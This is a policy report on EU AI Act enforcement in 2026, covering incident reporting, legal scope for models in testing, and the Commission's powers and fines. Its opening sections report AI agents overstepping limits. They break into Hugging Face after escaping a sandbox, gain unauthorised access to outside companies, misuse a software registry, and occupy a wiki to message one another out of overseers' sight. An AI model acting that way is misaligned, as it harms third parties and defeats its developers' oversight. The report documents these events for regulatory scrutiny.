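In May, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) used RubyGems, a public software registry. The registry stopped accepting new accounts for four days from 12 May and deleted over 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said the agents were only trying to get internet access for harmless tasks and gather public information. Outside security researchers, who made the episode public on 11 September, said the agents had also tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm that.

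OpenAI's agents also occupied a dormant German-language wiki based in Graz, Austria, for about two months, writing roughly 18,000 posts and using the site to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* places the incident in the spring and notes that nothing was stolen and nobody had shown measurable harm.

In the most serious known case, in July, models that OpenAI was testing left their sandbox, a closed test environment, and compromised part of the live systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, then announced it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI disclosed five days later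 that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies in a similar test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model had treated its route into the systems as part of the exercise.

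### Which incidents the AI Office heard about

| Incident | First public account | What the AI Office received |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and RubyGems | 11 September, from outside researchers | No formal report by 18 September |
| OpenAI and the Graz wiki | Early September; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | A report, which the Commission confirmed on 7 September without giving its date |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI | Notice from OpenAI before its role became public |
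| Anthropic and three organisations | End of July, from Anthropic | Notice from Anthropic before publication |
| Google and three companies | 18 September, from Google | No report publicly confirmed |

On 31 July, a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents before they became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident promptly. A notice before 21 July came within the Code's five days if OpenAI learned of its role on or after 16 July, when Hugging Face announced the attack, but it may have been late if OpenAI knew earlier. The official's remark also doesn't establish that either company's notice contained the seven points a first report needs.

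The wiki is harder to judge. Reuters, cited by The Next Web, found that OpenAI's leaders knew about it weeks before the company said anything in public. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when, so outsiders can't check whether it came without undue delay. It also isn't clear that any deadline applied. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI had treated the wiki as a case of misalignment and Hugging Face as a security incident. The Code sets its deadlines by the harm, and a wiki full of messages between agents doesn't fit any of its categories well and may have been only a near miss.

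Accounts of this report also conflict. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) lists the wiki among the incidents OpenAI did not report. Regnier's confirmation is stronger evidence because it came from a named official speaking about this incident. OpenAI may have reported the wiki only after outsiders had found it, which could explain the conflict.

OpenAI's record on RubyGems is the weakest. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. OpenAI had confirmed by 12 September that its agents were involved. Counting from that date, the Code's five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach fell on 17 September, the day before Euractiv published. If the incident only harmed property, OpenAI had until 27 September, and if the harm wasn't serious, it didn't have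 to report it. These dates assume that OpenAI learned of its agents' involvement only in September, four months after the incident. If it had known since May, any of the Code's deadlines would have passed long before.

Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly, since OpenAI reported the gravest case and left out a lesser one. But OpenAI also reported on the apparently harmless wiki, which suggests a broader reading. Publicity explains OpenAI's choice of cases about as well as severity does, because the wiki was already attracting attention when the Commission confirmed the report.

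OpenAI's explanation was that neither it nor the wider AI community had "a clear standard for how to report misalignment" (Euronews, 2026). This is a fair explanation for strange behaviour that hurts nobody but a poor one for break-ins, because the Code, which OpenAI had signed, had set a five-day deadline for reporting them since July 2025. On 16 September the company announced an internal framework for reporting such events faster and disclosed further cases of misalignment.

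All three of OpenAI's incidents happened after the reporting duty began in August 2025 but before the Commission could enforce it, so they are a fair test of the claim that developers already complied. As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic complied, and OpenAI probably did in the Hugging Face case. But developers can report only what they or someone else notices. Hugging Face itself detected the July attack, and outside researchers brought the other two OpenAI cases to public attention.

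Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover the events on the wiki. The EU's reporting duty is broader, though its threshold is uncertain.

### The information requests of October 2026

In August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers. In mid-September, Cornelißen noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) that the Commission had not said whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. The requests reportedly went mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the Office.

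In October the Commission became more open. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in an interview that it had demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026). On 9 October she told the scientific panel that advises on the Act that the requests covered evaluation by outsiders, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether companies test models in environments the models can't escape. She repeated these three topics in a speech in Dublin on 14 October, quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

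The same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to Hugging Face and to Claude's access to three organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published long accounts of their incidents and voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the Office still lacked information it considered necessary, which is relevant to the claim that developers already comply.

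The Euronews report contained no response from either company, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Their only public answer is therefore the voluntary documents, which predate the requests. A request for information is not a finding that a company broke the law.

Euronews reported that Virkkunen's panel of advisers, looking beyond these two cases, saw leading developers investing in ever more powerful models with inadequate security and feared that many incidents might go unreported.

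### Whether the Act reaches a model still in testing

OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model it never released. If the Act doesn't cover such models, OpenAI may not have had to tell the AI Office about that model's role in the company's most serious incident.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He told Euronews that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests, and that it is a stretch to say a company has put an agent into service when it escapes during development. Article 2(8) supports his reading, because it excludes research, testing and development activity on AI models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. So does the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which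 leaves out models that are still only used for research.

The Commission, by contrast, told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce each model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". An anonymous official, however, told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase. The Act becomes enforceable, the official said, if a model escapes and affects the EU market, "as was the case for Hugging Face". Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU. Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

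The two statements are compatible, because a duty can exist before the Commission chooses to enforce it. The Act's text also gives some support to the wide reading. Article 55(1)(b) covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as its release and use. Article 52 can require a provider to notify the Commission before training begins, so some duties clearly apply before a model is placed on the market.

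The virus comparison is less convincing as a legal argument. A laboratory is responsible for an escaped virus because of rules written for laboratories, and the dispute is over whether the AI Act contains such rules. The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory. A model that leaves a closed test by accident is not clearly part of such a trial.

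Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, takes neither side. He told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing. He described the Act as product legislation, which assumes that a company places a product on a market and is hard to apply when the product reaches other people without anybody selling it. He also pointed to the EU's directive on product liability, under which manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. With AI, he said, the question is whether that argument is enough or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent the loss of control.

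The Commission may not need to win the general argument about the exemption to show that the Hugging Face breach was reportable. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that one of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released in Europe. The exemption covers testing before a model reaches the market, so it is hard to apply to a model that customers can already buy. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) likewise argues that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI would have had a much stronger case for not reporting the breach if only the unreleased model had been involved.

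The Commission may also be able to apply the Act to some unreleased models, because its guidelines count certain internal uses, such as those essential to a product for outsiders, as placing a model on the market. An unreleased model that does much of the work of maintaining ChatGPT might qualify, but one used only for experiments probably wouldn't.

### What each reading would leave in place

| Duty | If the Act exempts testing before release | If duties run from the start of training |
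|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model | Stands, because Article 52 sets its own date | Stands |
| Evaluate the model and assess its risks | Must be complete by release | Continues throughout development |
| Keep a model secure while testing it | No duty under the Act until release | Stands |
| Report an escape by a model not yet released | No duty | Stands if the incident is serious; the Commission would enforce it if the escape affected the EU market |
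| Report a serious incident involving a released model | Stands | Stands |
| Monitor how people use the model | Starts at release | Starts at release |

Even under the narrow reading, a company would have to test a model before release, because it couldn't otherwise have a finished risk assessment on release day. A signatory must also take earlier incidents and near misses into account in that assessment, so the AI Office could learn from the Model Report that a model had escaped, though perhaps months later. If the company never released the model, the AI Office might not learn of the escape at all.

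The narrow reading also conflicts with what the Code's signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to do. They committed to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which the Code's preamble says includes development before a model reaches the market. They could reply that the Code is only a way of meeting the Act and can't extend it, which is also the Commission's official position. But a company that used this argument to avoid reporting a break-in would go back on a public promise, and could no longer cite the Code as proof that it complies with that part of the Act.

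Whichever reading prevails, other laws apply to a model that enters someone else's computers. A legal non-profit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. On 14 October the US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites.

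## How the Commission checks compliance

Most of what the AI Office knows about a frontier model, including whether it ever escaped a test environment, comes from the company that built it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand more information, test models itself, require changes and impose fines. By early December, it had publicly used only the first of these powers.

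### From informal talks to formal requests

The AI Office normally starts a case with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it discusses how a company assesses and limits risks and tries to get the company to improve weak practices. According to the European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, these talks began in 2025 and remain the Office's "first tool of choice". The Office expected to hold more of them after August 2026, and to use its formal powers where talks weren't enough.

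The European Commission's *Article 91* page sets out its mildest formal power, which is to request information. The Commission can demand the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require a provider to write, and anything else it needs to judge whether the provider complies. Its request must state the legal basis and purpose, list the information required, set a deadline and give the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send such a request. A provider may have its lawyers reply, but it remains responsible for what they write.

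The Commission can fine a company for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, without establishing any other breach. For example, it could fine a company that, when asked, carelessly said it used 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model when its own records showed 2 × 10^25. The Act ties this penalty to requests under Article 91, so it probably doesn't cover a careless remark in an informal talk. Companies on good terms with the Office may therefore face less legal pressure to get their facts right.

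It is less clear what happens to a company that doesn't answer. Euractiv reported that the Commission would send a second request and could fine the company if it ignored that one too. But Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any Article 91 request and doesn't mention a second. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, notes that the Office titled its first letters "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can't be fined for leaving a "simple request" unanswered, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. The Commission may have had that model in mind, but the AI Act doesn't treat simple requests differently, so a company that ignored the letter would risk a fine.

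### Testing the model itself

If a company's answers don't settle whether it complies, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office can also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, even if it doesn't suspect the company of breaking a rule. The Commission can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the company about the company's own tests and safeguards.

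*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how deep the access can go, which the Act doesn't specify. It came into force on 10 August, two weeks before the first requests went out. Evaluators may get the model's weights, the infrastructure it runs on and the ability to inspect and alter its internal state while they use it. They can have every level of access the provider's own employees have, as long as this suits the purpose of the evaluation. That could go well beyond the access developers reported giving outside testers in 2025.

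The provider may not set technical limits that materially hinder the evaluation, and the Commission can specify how fast the model must respond. It can also make the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' activity where the integrity and confidentiality of the test require this. A company that could read the test questions might prepare its next model for them. But the developer's logs may be the quickest way to notice a model acting against real systems, as Mythos 5 did when Britain's AI Security Institute tested it. Without those logs, evaluators would need good records of their own.

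The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. It normally chooses them through an open call and may keep a standing list, but it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. In judging independence, it must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the past 12 months. Neither automatically disqualifies an expert. A strict bar could have excluded some of the few qualified teams, because companies already use them to test models before release.

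A provider can object to an expert if it gives reasons. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that he or she doesn't meet the Act's criteria. This high standard makes it difficult for a provider to delay an evaluation by challenging one expert after another.

### Measures up to withdrawal or recall

After gathering information or testing a model, the Commission can request changes. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds:

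- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright, the training summary and the EU representative;
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if the Commission's own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it.

Although the Act uses the word "request", the Commission can fine a company that refuses. The first item on the list omits Article 55, which contains the duties on testing, risk and incidents. If a company had never assessed whether its model could help with cyberattacks, the Commission could fine it for breaching Article 55, but would apparently have to evaluate the model before requiring new safeguards. Withdrawal is subject only to the general condition that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". In practice, though, the Commission would struggle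 to defend withdrawing a model as proportionate if it hadn't examined the model first.

The AI Office can hold another structured dialogue before it requests a measure. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce a risk, for instance by limiting a hacking tool to vetted customers, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies often end an investigation by promising to change their conduct. The Commission can reopen its proceedings if the provider breaks its promise, if the decision to close the matter relied on false information, or if the model's risks change significantly.

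All this could take many months, so the implementing regulation adds a faster route. The Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is prima facie evidence of a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. These measures could include keeping a model off the market. A company might well contest such an order in court, because Articles 91 to 93 and 101 don't mention this power, and the Commission adopted the regulation under provisions about how to run evaluations and fining proceedings.

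### How large a fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives a single ceiling:

highest fine = 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

Turnover means the company's total sales in the previous financial year, including everything that has nothing to do with AI.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Highest possible fine |
|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
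| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million |

The two figures are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum fine is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. A firm with a turnover of €200 million could be fined up to 7.5 per cent of that, though any fine must be proportionate. Christoph puts the maximum for Google's parent company, Alphabet, at more than €9 billion.

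The same maximum fine applies whether a company has broken the rules, mishandled a request for information, refused a measure or denied access to its model. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1 per cent or €7.5 million, for withholding information or access, but Article 101 contains no such reduction. In each case the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It bases the amount on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and must take into account the company's commitments under the Code.

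The Commission can punish only some conduct. A model may still be in the grace period for older releases, and WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's bulletin, advises companies to record why they think a model qualifies. The implementing regulation doesn't settle whether the Commission can fine a company for what it did between August 2025, when the duties began, and August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. This matters for the incidents of spring and summer 2026, though a fine would be much easier to justify for a breach that continued past 2 August 2026.

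### The company's right to answer

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings. Under the implementing regulation, the company then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. Supporting evidence can go in annexes that don't count towards the limit. Fifty pages is short for a dispute about how a company tested a frontier model, so much of the technical argument will probably end up in the annexes.

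The company can see every document that the findings mention, with other people's business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the rest of the file unredacted, except for the authorities' internal papers, but may not share the contents with the company. This lets them check whether the Commission has overlooked something that helps the company, without revealing a competitor's secrets to it.

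The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of the breach if it was continuing. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. If a breach ended on 1 March 2027, the Commission would have until March 2032. A request in March 2030 would extend that to March 2035, and later steps could extend it to March 2037 at most, not counting time spent in court. On appeal, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

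### Proving compliance without the Code

The AI Office checks signatories against the Code, so they know in advance roughly what they will have to show. A provider that hasn't signed must report its measures to the Office and show through "other adequate means" that they comply. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis against the Code.

For Meta, this applies to every duty. Documentation shouldn't be too hard, because the lists in Annexes XI and XII are legally binding whether or not a company signs the Code, and Meta can still fill in the Code's form. Safety is harder. If Meta has a model in the upper tier, it would have to list its own equivalent beside each of the Code's measures, from outside testing to risk tiers and incident deadlines.

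Non-signatories can also expect more requests from the Commission, because it understands less about how they comply. It will typically want more detail, including on changes they make to a model throughout its life. By not signing, Meta stayed free to choose its methods, but it has to justify each of them and knows less in advance about what the AI Office will accept.

xAI is in both positions at once, since it signed only the safety chapter. It gains less from rejecting the other two than it might appear, because the Act itself requires the documentation, a copyright policy and a training-data summary that names any crawlers it used.

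Another advantage of signing is access to the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and which aims to get companies to apply the Code consistently. The Office announced it on 2 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Membership is optional, and BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* reports that most signatories joined. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July, the group discussed model safety, systemic risk and copyright (CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*). Members can learn how the Office interprets a vague passage before it becomes an issue for them. Meta is not a member because it did not sign the Code.

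### The first requests, August 2026

Sources differ by about a week on when the Commission sent its first requests. Mätzler, a lawyer who works for recipients, gives 24 August. That date fits a Euractiv interview published on 26 August, in which Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives 1 September, the day Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported the news with a written statement from Virkkunen. The August date is better supported, and 1 September is probably when the story spread.

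Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, described two strands, as quoted by Cornelißen. One concerned safety and security in the most advanced models, and the other copyright and transparency. Virkkunen told Euractiv what the safety questions covered:

- how a company protects its models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
- how much access it gives outside evaluators, and what it does with safety recommendations from outside;
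- how it monitors the use of a model after release.

Several reports say the requests as a whole went to more than 30 recipients, but Euractiv gives that figure for the copyright questions. Only some developers of the most advanced models got the safety questions. Mätzler likewise reports that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

The Commission didn't name any recipients in August. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral AI didn't immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. The Code had 21 full signatories in September, so even if all of them had received a request, about ten or more recipients can't have been full signatories.

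Virkkunen said the Commission didn't send August letters to some providers because it was already in close contact with them, so receiving a letter didn't mean a company was under suspicion, nor did the lack of one mean approval. Some of the copyright requests went to companies that hadn't answered informal questions, so the Office moved from informal questions to formal ones, as it had said it would.

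### What had come of them by December

By early December 2026, the Commission hadn't announced an evaluation under Article 92, a measure under Article 93 or a fine on any model provider. It hadn't published the companies' answers either.

After the October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, the Commission asked for further details, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which summarises a report by the news outlet Rapporteur. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. This last question concerns whether the companies' methods of oversight still work, and an evaluation with deep access could help answer it.

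### Staff and sources of information

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported on 28 July that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. Two days later, a Commission official gave slightly different figures, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The official said the whole AI Office had 145 people, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance.

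If all 38 safety staff only supervised the 5 to 15 companies that the Code's drafters expected to have systemic-risk duties, there would be about 2.5 to 7.6 people per company. Each new model also generally comes with a long Model Report. The Office can read these reports and ask good questions about them, but it probably can't repeat the important tests on every model, even with hired experts.

The Commission may get more staff to monitor AI companies. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that 38 additional people would begin this work. Soares reported more cautiously that the Commission had proposed 38 extra posts, which still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Soares's account is safer to rely on because it includes this condition. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people by 2030 to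 supervise general-purpose models alone.

The Office can also learn from people outside it. According to Mätzler, it has opened a complaint tool, a confidential whistleblower tool and a channel for downstream providers, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff during an investigation, according to McNeil. An employee who has seen a worrying test result that the company left out of its Model Report could tell the Office more than another round of written questions would.

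A downstream provider, such as a firm building a recruitment tool on someone else's model, would notice quickly if its supplier refused to hand over the required documentation. If the firm's formal complaint leads the Commission to open proceedings, the Commission must hear the firm's views before closing the proceedings without a decision on a fine.

### Are requests enough?

Before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society groups wrote a letter urging the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve", and argued that the rules would lose credibility if it never imposed penalties. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would set the tone for years. That gave the Commission until early February 2027 at the latest. She wanted it to focus its small staff on the few companies with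 the most capable models and not to wait for a major incident before acting.

In November, three non-profits, The Future Society, Pour Demain and CeSIA, wrote to EU leaders together with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, they want the Commission to follow its requests with its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check what companies report about, for example, computation and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations.

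The Commission says enforcement is already under way. When asked on 11 September about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Regnier replied that the Act "is fully enforced" and no longer just rules on paper. He said it was high time for these providers to get their advanced models under control, and pointed out that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen observed that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

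Regnier was right that the powers are real. A formal request has legal force, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its turnover for a false answer. But the Commission had shown only that it would request information. Its record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that four months without a fine is normal. According to Christoph, it opened formal proceedings against X within months of that law's duties taking effect for the largest platforms in August 2023, but none of the early cases led to a fine within a year. The Commission's team for that work was also larger and more experienced. Fines on American companies have political consequences too. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American firms.

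The critics have a stronger case for verification than for quick penalties. The Commission has to establish a breach before it can fine anyone, and so far its evidence about frontier models has come largely from the companies. Evaluating one model under Article 92 would let the Commission check a developer's reported test results against its own tests. Other developers would then have reason to expect that their results might be checked too.
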